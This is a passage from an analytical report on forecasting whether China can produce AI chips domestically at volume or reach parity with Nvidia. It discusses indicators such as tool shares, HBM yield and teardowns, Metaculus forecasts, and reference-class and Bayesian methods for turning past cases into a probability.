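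Chinese models have also lost some of their cost advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index at an average cost of $1.01 per task. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08, so the same budget buys about a fifth as many tasks from a weaker model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that companies with closed models may be able to train them continually on user feedback. It describes the long-run contest as more about economics than ability, since income pays for further investment.

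Some evidence points the other way. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close a lag of about four months in less than a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and it published its analysis before the American gains of the autumn.

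How much the new demand for computing power hurts followers depends largely on whether they can still copy the leaders' discoveries. If agents at American companies find better training methods and the methods leak within months, Chinese developers get much of the benefit without running the agents. If the companies keep the methods and their best models to themselves, published research and distillation become less useful.

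Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax already describe computing power as their main constraint. Meanwhile, more developers are training on Chinese chips. Hu and colleagues write that China Telecom is training trillion-parameter models on Ascend, and 第一财经 reported in a November headline that Alibaba's Qwen team is training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit.

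## Which indicators should a forecaster watch?

News that a company has trained a model on Chinese chips can mean several things, depending on who made the chips' memory and which stages of training the company counted. A useful indicator must be precise enough that two people with the same evidence would record the same reading. Outsiders must also be able to measure it, and its readings should help predict success or failure.

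Past cases suggest ten indicators, five of which can change before output does: the domestic share of tools, the movement of engineers, the control of projects, yield, and cost. The other five mostly confirm what has already happened: working output, the foreign share of parts, purchases by buyers who have a choice, models trained on domestic chips, and growth relative to the frontier. The early indicators give more warning but also more false alarms, since a project with good machines and engineers can still fail.

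An indicator reading should change a forecast only if it differs from what the forecaster expected. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to nearly triple each year, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. If output only doubles in 2027, a forecaster who had accepted that projection should lower their estimate, even if headlines describe rapid growth.

### Why a single index isn't enough

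Analysts often sum up a country's progress in one number. For chipmaking tools, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites two figures from a Chinese research firm. In 2025, domestic tools made up about 23% of what Chinese companies spent on equipment and 35% of the tools installed in Chinese factories. If both figures cover the same tools, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

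It is unclear whether the 35% is Chinese tools' share of all the tools in factories or only of those installed in 2025. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, puts the share a year earlier at about 25%. If factories increased their stock of tools by a fifth in 2025, about 85% of the new tools would have had to be Chinese to raise the share of all tools to 35%. The figure therefore more likely covers only the tools installed that year.

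Averages also hide large differences between types of tool. Yole Group, a market research firm, estimates that Chinese suppliers met over 30% of domestic demand in 2025 for tools that deposit, etch and polish layers on a wafer, but only about 12% for ion implanters and inspection equipment. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had 10.2% of world sales for etching and cleaning tools and 0.2% for lithography tools.

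A factory needs every type of tool. If domestic suppliers can provide etching machines for twenty production lines but lithography machines for only one, the country can build only one line without imports, however high the average domestic share across tool types is. An index based on the scarcest tool would therefore be more useful than an average.

Indices of finished chips have the same weakness. In the first half of 2026, Chinese foundries filled their factories and raised prices at older nodes. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that this did nothing to close the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced chips. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast of 66% self-sufficiency at advanced nodes by 2035, which nobody can score without knowing which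 nodes will count as advanced by then.

### Tools, engineers and control of projects

The tool indicator should cover only production lines that make 7 nm-class logic or the memory for HBM, and it should give a separate share for each type of tool. East Germany's megabit chip shows why separate shares are needed, because 15 of the 84 types of equipment it required had no named supplier in the Soviet bloc. A forecaster can look for evidence in tender documents, customs records and foreign suppliers' accounts.

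A company's overall share of domestic tools can be high while its best lines still need imports. The memory maker YMTC wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese, but its advanced flash memory still depends on foreign equipment (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). The share can also rise because the state requires it. An expert quoted by Electronics360 said the authorities now grant construction licences only to new factories that use a minimum proportion of domestic equipment. Repeat orders above the minimum would be better evidence that the tools work.

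Purchases of foreign tools are harder to interpret, because they show dependence but also allow more output in the next few years. According to a report relayed by TrendForce, Chinese purchases from the five leading foreign suppliers reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66% from 2022, and about 70% of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year went to Chinese customers. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

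Customs records can miss part of this trade. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China's direct imports of American chip tools fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, but that Chinese buyers were also getting American tools through Southeast Asia. Suppliers' sales records avoid this problem. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used them to show that most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies.

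Tool orders can give years of warning. Besi, the leading maker of one type of machine for hybrid bonding, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Huawei does not plan to use hybrid bonding to stack the logic in its AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI calls such sales figures a noisy signal, and some of the machines may be for other products.

Another early sign is the number of engineers who have run the relevant process at a leading company and now work for the denied actor. Former ASML engineers helped build China's EUV prototype. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that American and Japanese toolmakers taught it parts of the manufacturing process. Outsiders can track these hires through career profiles, trade-secret cases and inventors' names on patents, though a secret project will hide its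 recruits.

Hiring can also be a misleading indicator. HSMC recruited a famous chief executive and more than 400 staff but never made a chip. Recruits contribute more if they join a production line that is already running and stay for several years. A forecaster should also note which shortage they fill, since ten people who have made mirrors for EUV machines could help China more than another hundred chip designers.

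Iraq's nuclear program and HSMC suggest that a forecaster should ask who can stop a project and how soon they stop a hopeless one. Iraq's nuclear scientists knew they would miss their deadline, but nobody told Saddam Hussein. One measure is the time from the first unpaid bills or court orders to closure. HSMC lasted 15 months after a court suspended its land rights. Jiangsu Advanced Memory couldn't pay salaries in 2020 but didn't enter bankruptcy until 2023. Quanxin, the second scheme of HSMC's founder, stopped before it ordered any equipment.

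Closing a project quickly can be a mistake, because a rule that ended every loss-making project would have ended CXMT. Losses justify closing a project only if it also keeps missing technical goals. Forecasters therefore need to know whether independent engineers review those goals and whether their reports reach the people who control the funding. China publishes little about either, so this is the hardest of the ten indicators to measure.

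### Yield and cost

In the Soviet bloc, low yields made chips expensive and kept production small. Chipmakers rarely publish their yields, so outsiders rely on leaks or compare the number of wafers a factory processes with the number of chips its customers ship. According to a Financial Times report relayed by TechPowerUp, the yield of Huawei's AI chips rose from 20% to 40% within a year.

Such figures depend on the size of the die. Rearranging the yield formula gives a measure that allows for it:

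defects per cm² = −ln(yield) ÷ die area in cm²

If the report referred to the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies, a 40% yield implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. On the same process, the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would yield about 58%. Huawei's switch to smaller dies could therefore raise the reported yield by almost half without any improvement in the factory. A leaked figure may also exclude packaging losses, or include partly faulty chips that Huawei can still sell.

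For memory, the number to watch is CXMT's HBM yield, because HBM limits Huawei's output more than logic does. A rise above 50% by the end of 2027 would be good news for China. A yield still below 35% then would suggest that CXMT's engineers hadn't found the main cause of the faults.

To judge whether a working product can spread, a forecaster can track the ratio of its domestic price per unit of computing power to the world price over several product generations. East Germany's memory chips went from about nine times the Western price to perhaps a hundred times. A forecaster who saw the ratio rising in 1988 would have had good reason to doubt the megabit chip, even if its engineers met every technical deadline.

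At the price Epoch AI assumed, Huawei's 950DT costs about 3.4 times as much per unit of computing power as Nvidia's B300, or more than five times as much if that price doesn't include Huawei's recent increase. But Huawei raised the price during a shortage, so the increase may be a poor guide to production costs. Subsidies can also distort prices by pushing them down.

Profit margins help a forecaster judge whether toolmakers are winning orders by underpricing their equipment. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly didn't improve. The two largest jumps in profit came mostly from items unrelated to selling equipment. These companies can make tools that factories will buy, but they may be winning some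 orders with prices too low to sustain.

### Indicators that confirm progress

The most direct confirmation of catch-up is the number of tested, working chips that reach customers each month, converted to H100-equivalents. This measure would have exposed the failures of HSMC, which made nothing, and of East Germany's megabit chip project, which made only small quantities. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so outsiders have to estimate it from wafers, yields, memory supply and customers' orders. The estimate should separate chips with Chinese memory from chips that use stockpiled or smuggled parts.

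National chip totals are almost useless for forecasting domestic AI catch-up. China made 484 billion chips of all kinds in 2025, almost 4.5 times as many as in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). Huawei's 800,000 AI chips were fewer than two in every million of these.

Factory capacity is closer to the target but can still mislead. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and more advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, but many of those wafers are used for phone chips. JP Morgan, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, counts AI output in "700 mm²-equivalent" dies, so a switch to smaller dies doesn't look like growth.

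Users' complaints are a useful check on optimistic production figures. Founders have little reason to understate the quality of a new product, yet MiniMax's founder backed up the complaint about computing power by giving the company's new M4 model only 50 out of 100, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

Teardowns show which parts are foreign. A list of critical parts is a better record than a percentage, because a chip that is 95% domestic by value can still be impossible to make without the other 5%. The clearest example is the 910C, which has foreign memory and logic dies. According to Epoch AI, its builders had obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

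A teardown can't show which machines made a part, and one sample may not represent later batches. It can also miss other parts of the system, such as Huawei's network switches and data-centre CPUs, which Patel and colleagues believe TSMC also made. A forecaster should therefore ask for a teardown of a complete server, ideally one bought from an ordinary customer at least six months after launch.

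Purchases by buyers who have alternatives show whether a product is good enough to compete. Huawei's phone customers could choose another brand, while Robotron's customers in the Soviet bloc had few other options. For AI chips, the buyers to watch are those that could legally and practically have bought a comparable foreign chip. Market share inside China is a poor measure because the US and Chinese governments both restrict what Chinese companies can buy.

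In 2024 Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, most of them deliberately weakened versions, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped about half as many Ascend chips that year. More recently, the price of H200 servers in China tripled, which suggests that buyers still badly wanted American chips. Repeat orders from companies outside China, made without Chinese loans or subsidies, would be strong evidence in Huawei's favour.

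Users can also show their preferences by what they assign their engineers to work on. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips, as Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. This is better evidence than a purchase that officials encouraged, since other companies can now test the software themselves. But the software covers only inference, and DeepSeek might have chosen Nvidia's chips if it could have bought enough of them.

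Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, describes Chinese chips as successful in inference but struggling with training. By June 2026, more Chinese developers were trying domestic chips for earlier stages of training, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*. For this indicator, a model should count as domestically trained only if its developer did both pretraining and post-training on domestic chips and named their type and number. Even then, the developer may have run early experiments on Nvidia chips or used training data from a foreign model.

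The last indicator is the ratio of the denied actor's output to the frontier's, tracked over time. Growth in output alone can be mistaken for catching up. Under the Ryad programme, the bloc made thousands more computers while IBM stayed seven to eight years ahead. The ratio usually relies on rated speeds, which can overstate the follower's performance. Epoch AI's conversion puts the 910C at about 80% of an H100's performance. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60%, which would mean each 910C adds about a quarter less computing power than Epoch AI estimates.

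### What forecasting platforms ask

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a group of questions about Chinese chips:

| Event | Forecast in autumn 2025 | Forecast in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production at 5 nm or below before 2030 | 99% | 85% |
| Volume production at 3 nm or below before 2030 | 91% | 75% |
| Volume production at 2 nm or below before 2030 | 50% | 44% |
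| Volume production with EUV before 2033 | 90% | 87% |
| Chinese EUV machine on the market before 2033 | 80% | 90% |

The autumn figures come from two questions by the user DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), one of them *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* The later figures come from the Metaculus question *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*. Only a few dozen people answered each question.

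These users are much more optimistic about nodes than Epoch AI, which expects SMIC to stay at about 5 nm until at least the end of the decade. Part of the disagreement may come from node names, since a foundry can call a process "3 nm" without matching the density of TSMC's. When Metaculus asked about density, users gave only a 21% chance that a Chinese factory would exceed 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. Density makes a better forecasting question because analysts can check it by taking a chip apart.

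The Metaculus crowd's record on Chinese chips is too short to judge. One question, opened in 2024, asked whether a Chinese company would place a large order for AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. It resolved as yes, and the crowd's final forecast was 50%. Over the question's lifetime, the crowd scored slightly worse than a forecaster who always answered 50% would have.

Another Metaculus question is whether a Chinese frontier model will have used mainly Chinese chips by 2027. The forecast was 54% early on (Metaculus, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained*). By September 2025 it was probably close to 85%, because users of a related Metaculus question (2025) gave a 44% chance that it would be above that level a week later. LongCat-2.0 might now count, depending on what "frontier" means and whether a chip with TSMC dies is Chinese.

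Some questions avoid these problems. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) required a speed of at least 90 wafers an hour and excluded prototypes. The initiative's users gave this a 45% chance of happening before 2030. ASML's latest machine handles about 180 wafers an hour. The 15-watt light source that Langdao Silex presented in October has 6% of the power of ASML's, so if speed rises in proportion to brightness, it would manage about 11 wafers an hour, far below the threshold. The rules for *China produces 3nm chips before 2027?*, a question on a play-money prediction site, include yield and exclude company press reports as evidence.

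### Signals that have misled people

The useful date to watch is when a factory's first paying customer receives chips, because the factory's opening shows only that the company has a building. Announced budgets are a poor guide to spending and a worse one to output. HSMC, for example, received about 12% of its planned 128 billion yuan. Ceremonies are no more reliable. HSMC celebrated the arrival of its lithography machine a month before mortgaging it.

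Patents can reveal what engineers are trying to do, but not whether the invention works or whether anyone can make it cheaply. By 2024 both Huawei and the toolmaker SMEE had applied for patents on EUV equipment, but neither had a machine capable of volume production.

Official targets show where money will probably go. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that Chinese planners named lithography a strategic technology in a national science plan long before the American export controls. Chinese companies had only 0.2% of the world lithography market in 2025. Targets have worked better in some other industries. The USCC's *Made in China 2025* found that China tended to miss its goals where a few strong foreign companies controlled the specialised knowledge and newcomers had to invest heavily upfront. Advanced chips fit that description much better than electric cars do, so China's success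 with electric cars is weak evidence that it will meet its chip targets.

Claims about domestic content need the same caution. SMEE says over 90% of the key parts in its main lithography machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A machine can meet that standard and still depend on a foreign lens. Share prices can also react to news that contains little information about performance. In July 2026, a report that China would make about five immersion DUV machines that year and 20 the next took roughly $44 billion off ASML's market value, James writes. The report didn't establish how quickly or accurately the machines worked.

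### Current readings

The thresholds in the table are judgements based on the cases and on Epoch AI's projections. A forecaster could choose others but should write them down before seeing the next reading. Most of the Russian readings date from 2022 or earlier.

| Indicator | Type | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate | China, late 2026 | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic tools on advanced lines | Early | SMIC sells 7 nm chips made with Chinese lithography machines by 2028 | New lines still need imported lithography in 2028 | 35% of tools on all lines in 2025; SMIC testing a Chinese immersion machine | Angstrem-T bought a used American line |
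| Experienced engineers | Early | Teams with HBM or EUV experience join and stay | Key recruits leave within two years | Recruits from ASML and leading memory makers | Unknown |
| Control of projects | Early | Hopeless projects close within a year of the first unpaid bills | Funding continues after repeated technical failures | 15 months at HSMC; no recent count | Claims over "missing" equipment at Angstrem-T |
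| Yield | Early | CXMT's HBM above 50% by the end of 2027 | Still below 35% | 20–30% | Unknown |
| Cost per unit of computing power | Early | Ratio to Nvidia's falls over two generations | Ratio rises | About 3.4, perhaps over 5 | Unknown |
| Working output with Chinese HBM | Confirms | Over 40,000 H100-equivalents a month on average in 2027 | Under 20,000 | About 10,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, probably fewer | Unknown |
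| Foreign parts | Confirms | Teardown of a 950DT server finds no critical foreign part | Teardown finds foreign HBM or logic | 910C has both; 950DT not yet clear | TSMC made Baikal and Elbrus processors until 2022 |
| Free buyers | Confirms | Repeat foreign orders without subsidies | Chinese buyers return to Nvidia when they can | Buyers pay triple for H200 servers | Mainly military customers |
| Models trained on domestic chips | Confirms | Model within six months of the frontier, on chips without foreign parts | Leading developers still pretrain on Nvidia in 2028 | Several models, at least some on 910Cs | Unknown |
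| Growth relative to the frontier | Confirms | Output with Chinese HBM above 2% of Nvidia's in 2028 | Below 0.5% | About 0.5% | Mikron's technology 20–30 years old in 2022 |

China looks stronger on some of the early indicators than on those that confirm progress. It has recruited experienced people and is installing more domestic tools, but few of its AI chips contain Chinese HBM, and Chinese buyers still want Nvidia chips. This pattern is consistent with a catch-up that is succeeding, but also with one whose new factories will fall short. Russia's known readings are weak at both stages, though six of the ten rows have no reading or only an old legal dispute.

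Some of the Chinese indicators should change soon. CXMT planned to start making HBM3E by the end of 2026, and CXMT's yield in the following months will show whether Huawei can replace its stockpile of foreign memory. Huawei's 950DT should also reach enough customers for an independent teardown. In 2027, whether SMIC orders more Chinese immersion lithography machines after testing them will be more informative than how many the manufacturer says it can build.

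## How can the indicators be turned into a probability?

If CXMT's HBM yield doubles in 2027, a forecaster should consider domestic AI chips more likely, but still needs a starting probability and a rule for how far to move it. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster bases the starting probability on how similar past projects turned out, before considering the details of the new one.

### Inside and outside views

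*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) separates what a forecaster knows about a particular case from what they know about similar cases. When forecasting a new novel's sales, for example, they may know about its author and plot as well as how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely too much on the particular case, and called the resulting habit of underestimating time and cost the "planning fallacy". Each possible setback looks unlikely, so planners ignore it. But if a project faces ten independent setbacks, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%.

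*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to take 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

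Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to move the forecaster's own estimate toward the average of the reference class:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0, when the forecaster's impressions predict nothing, to 1, when they predict perfectly. Suppose a forecaster expects a chipmaker to produce 1 million chips, similar programmes have delivered 40% of what people expected, and r is 0.5. The corrected estimate is 700,000, halfway between 400,000 and 1 million. The example forecasts a ratio, as Kahneman and Tversky recommended for projects that look too different to compare. A Soviet mainframe and a Chinese AI chip have little in common, but the output of each can be measured against its production plan.

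### What Flyvbjerg found in large projects

Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg reported average cost overruns of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement in 70 years. He blamed both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people who wanted their projects approved.

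An average cost overrun doesn't show how large the worst overruns can be. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 4,677 computing projects with known budgets and final costs. The median project came in on budget, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the budget. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and those projects overrun by 447% on average. If both sets of figures describe the same projects, that 18% accounts for essentially all of the average overrun.

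Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a curve to the projects that cost at least twice their budget. On that curve, about 12% of these projects cost more than ten times their budget, and the actual share was slightly higher. They suggest that extreme overruns happen because a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it. An AI chip programme has the same weakness, since a shortage of memory can leave good logic dies unused.

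Adding conditions for success lowers the success rate sharply. Budzier's data now cover more than 22,000 projects of many kinds. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that half met their budgets, 8% also finished on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. A forecast should therefore give a much lower probability to chips that are domestic, plentiful and cheap than to chips that are merely domestic.

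These records are a poor direct guide to technology denial. The computing data leave out cancelled projects, so a company like HSMC wouldn't appear in them. A project can also go over budget without failing technically. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies and found that the method usually improved cost estimates when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. But some researchers think complexity and ordinary error explain overruns better than bias does. A study of 57 dams also found that the method would have stopped some good projects along with bad ones. Similarly, a strict rule that states denied a technology fail to develop it would have wrongly predicted CXMT's failure.

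### A prior from the denied projects

The eleven denied computing projects already sorted by grade form a more relevant class. Three of them reached volume production. Laplace's rule turns such a count into a prior, the probability a forecaster holds before looking at new evidence:

prior = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps a small sample from producing a probability of 0% or 100%. Three successes in eleven cases give 4 ÷ 13, or 31%. The answer depends on how the forecaster counts:

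| Choice | Successes | Cases | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases as sorted | 3 | 11 | 31% |
| Ryad counts as a success | 4 | 11 | 38% |
| Plan Calcul counts as a failure | 2 | 11 | 23% |
| Drop the four supercomputers | 3 | 7 | 44% |
| Chinese projects only | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Success excludes chips made on imported machines | 1 | 11 | 15% |
| Success means parity | 0 | 11 | 8% |

There is a good case for dropping the supercomputers, because their builders never needed large output. The 15% row matters most for forecasting complete independence, since Huawei's phone chip and the Chinese memory chips both relied on foreign equipment.

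The 8% for parity is probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule starts from a 50% chance, which is too generous for something that has never happened. If the starting chance is 1 in M, the chance after N failures should be 1 ÷ (N + M). With a starting chance of 1 in 10, eleven failures lower the chance of parity to 1 in 21, or about 5%. According to Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, the rule does worst when the record is short and there is already reason to expect a long wait, both of which are true here.

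### Updating on two indicators

The next step is to apply Bayes' rule again, multiplying the odds of success by each new reading's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the reading if the project will succeed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the project will fail.

Take the question of whether China will ever reach volume production of AI chips with Chinese logic dies and Chinese HBM. Two of the indicators that should soon change are CXMT's yield and a teardown of Huawei's 950DT. All the numbers below are illustrative, because too few past cases have comparable readings to estimate them:

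| Reading | If China will succeed | If China will fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM yield above 50% by the end of 2027 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| HBM yield of 50% or less | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Teardown finds only Chinese HBM | 70% | 40% | 1.75 |
| Teardown finds foreign HBM | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

A prior of 31% means odds of 4 to 9, or 0.44. A yield above 50% triples the odds to 1.33, which is a probability of 57%. If the teardown then finds foreign HBM, the odds halve to 0.67 and the probability falls to 40%. The same arithmetic gives the other results:

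| Readings | Prior 15% | Prior 31% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High yield, Chinese HBM | 49% | 70% | 84% |
| High yield, foreign HBM | 21% | 40% | 60% |
| Low yield, Chinese HBM | 14% | 28% | 47% |
| Low yield, foreign HBM | 4% | 10% | 20% |

With these ratios, the readings matter more than the choice of prior. Two people who start with priors of 15% and 50% will both move a long way in the same direction, though they will still disagree.

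Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two readings are independent once the final outcome is fixed. But a high yield at CXMT makes Chinese HBM in the teardown more likely whether or not the whole effort succeeds, so the teardown adds less information. If its ratio after a high yield is 1.2 instead of 1.75, the top result for the 31% prior falls from 70% to 62%. A forecaster also mustn't count the same fact twice. Huawei's phone chip already counts as a success in the prior, so it can't also be new evidence that SMIC is capable.

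### Catching a moving target

Volume production can have a fixed threshold, but parity means catching a leader who is still growing. If both sides keep growing at steady rates, then

years to parity = ln(gap) ÷ ln(follower's growth ÷ leader's growth)

Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents is about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. If Huawei's output quadruples every year while Nvidia's triples, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.33 each year and closes in about 11 years. If Huawei's output grows sixfold each year and Nvidia's still triples, the gap closes in about five years.

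Those growth rates are only examples. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which means roughly doubling each year. If Nvidia kept that pace, Huawei would have to quadruple its output every year to catch up in five years, an increase of about a thousandfold in all. In Epoch AI's optimistic memory scenario, Huawei's output also roughly doubles each year until 2030. If Nvidia kept doubling, the ratio between their outputs would stay about the same.

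With Chinese HBM only, Epoch AI expects the gap to halve from 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. At that pace the remaining 100-fold gap would take about 13 years to close, which puts parity around 2041. Small errors in the projection move the date a long way:

| Gap in 2028 | Years from 2028 to parity |
|---|---|
| 80-fold | about 10 |
| 100-fold | about 13 |
| 125-fold | about 21 |

A worse problem with the extrapolation is that the same two years of projections can imply either parity in 2041 or no parity at all. Epoch AI's gap is the product of two others. The gap in memory shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. If both trends continued, China would have as much usable HBM as Nvidia by about the middle of 2030, but each gigabyte would support 41 times less computing power than Nvidia's. For the total gap to keep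 shrinking after that, China would need several times as much HBM as Nvidia, and eventually hundreds of times as much. If its supply only kept level with Nvidia's, the total gap would start to widen again.

The formula is safer for working out what a claim requires. For parity by 2038, the 100-fold gap would have to shrink by a factor of 1.58 every year for ten years, compared with 1.41 in Epoch AI's projection. A forecaster can then ask how likely anyone is to sustain that pace.

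### How much can eleven cases show?

Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, three successes in eleven cases imply a 90% chance that the true success rate is between 12% and 53%. A forecaster who quotes the prior as 31% should therefore treat it as meaning roughly "probably less than even".

The cases also influenced one another. Five came from the Soviet bloc, whose members shared designs and waited for the same late deliveries, and four came from China. If outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the eleven cases contain about as much information as four or five independent ones. This hardly changes the prior, but it widens the range around it and gives the forecaster more reason to update on new evidence.

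China's size is the best reason to distrust the reference class. A reference class captures the general risk of a type of project but misses what is special about any one of them, a limit that *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) discusses for very large energy projects. China has a bigger home market than any earlier denied state and can fund more failed attempts. But Budzier told the Project Management Institute that the strongest warning of a cost blowout is when people on a project call it unique. A forecaster who wants to adjust for China's size should therefore say which past failures greater size would have prevented. A larger market could have helped East Germany raise its yields, but it wouldn't have supplied the ion implanter the country lacked.

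The adjustment can use the same arithmetic. Two of the three successes were Chinese, compared with two of the eight failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises the probability from 31% to 54%. That is close to the 50% from counting Chinese projects alone because both use the same evidence. Applying the ratio to the 50% prior would therefore count China's advantages twice.

The leader's future growth is uncertain as well. If Huawei's output quadruples each year, the time needed to close the 26-fold gap depends heavily on Nvidia:

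| Nvidia's yearly growth | Years to parity |
|---|---|
| 2 times | about 5 |
| 3 times | about 11 |
| 3.5 times | about 24 |
| 4 times | never |

A fall in AI investment could slow Nvidia, though Huawei's customers might cut their spending too. If AI gets better at designing chips, Nvidia has more computing power to use for it, but Huawei may have more to gain because it can't get denser circuits. A slowdown at the frontier wouldn't bring parity immediately. Epoch AI calculates that if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030, even in the optimistic memory scenario. Huawei would then need almost three more years to catch up if it kept doubling its output every year.

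### Writing a question that can be scored

The vague forecast "China will have its own advanced AI chips by 2028" could be made specific by asking whether Huawei will deliver at least 1 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in 2028. Only chips whose logic dies and HBM came from Chinese factories would count. The latest median estimate Epoch AI has published by 30 June 2029 would determine the answer.

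| Element | Choice in this question | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Volume production | Whether a few working samples count |
| Threshold | 1 million H100-equivalents | How much output is "large" |
| Date | Delivered during 2028 | Whether an announcement or a first shipment counts |
| Domestic inputs | Logic dies and HBM, but not machines | Whether imported lithography disqualifies a chip |
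| Source | Epoch AI's median on a fixed day | Which of several estimates to believe |

The question should also fix how chips are converted into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. By that method, each 950DT counts as about half an H100, so the threshold equals roughly 2 million 950DT chips. The rules need a second source in case Epoch AI stops publishing. A teardown requirement would also help, because Epoch AI infers Huawei's output partly from memory supply. Without it, a forecaster who relies on Epoch AI's model could look accurate only because the forecast and the outcome rest on the same assumptions.

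A single threshold gives little information about the size of an error. Separate forecasts for 500,000, 1 million and 2 million show what range the forecaster expects, and the probabilities must fall as the threshold rises. The forecaster could also estimate the probability that Huawei's output will exceed 2% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia reaches 100 million, Huawei could pass 1 million and still fall short of 2%.

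A dated question also needs a lower prior than an open-ended one, because the eleven cases had no common deadline. If half of the 31% chance of eventual success falls before the end of 2028, the case record gives about 15%. Epoch AI's median for 2028 is just under 1 million H100-equivalents, which implies a probability just under 50%. Epoch's projection uses much more information about China's factories than the case record does, but it depends on CXMT's expansion going to plan, and its estimate of Chinese HBM for 2026 already looks too high. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a simulation in which combining a reference class with a detailed model produced smaller errors than using either alone. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a little under a third, which seems a reasonable forecast until CXMT's yield figures arrive.
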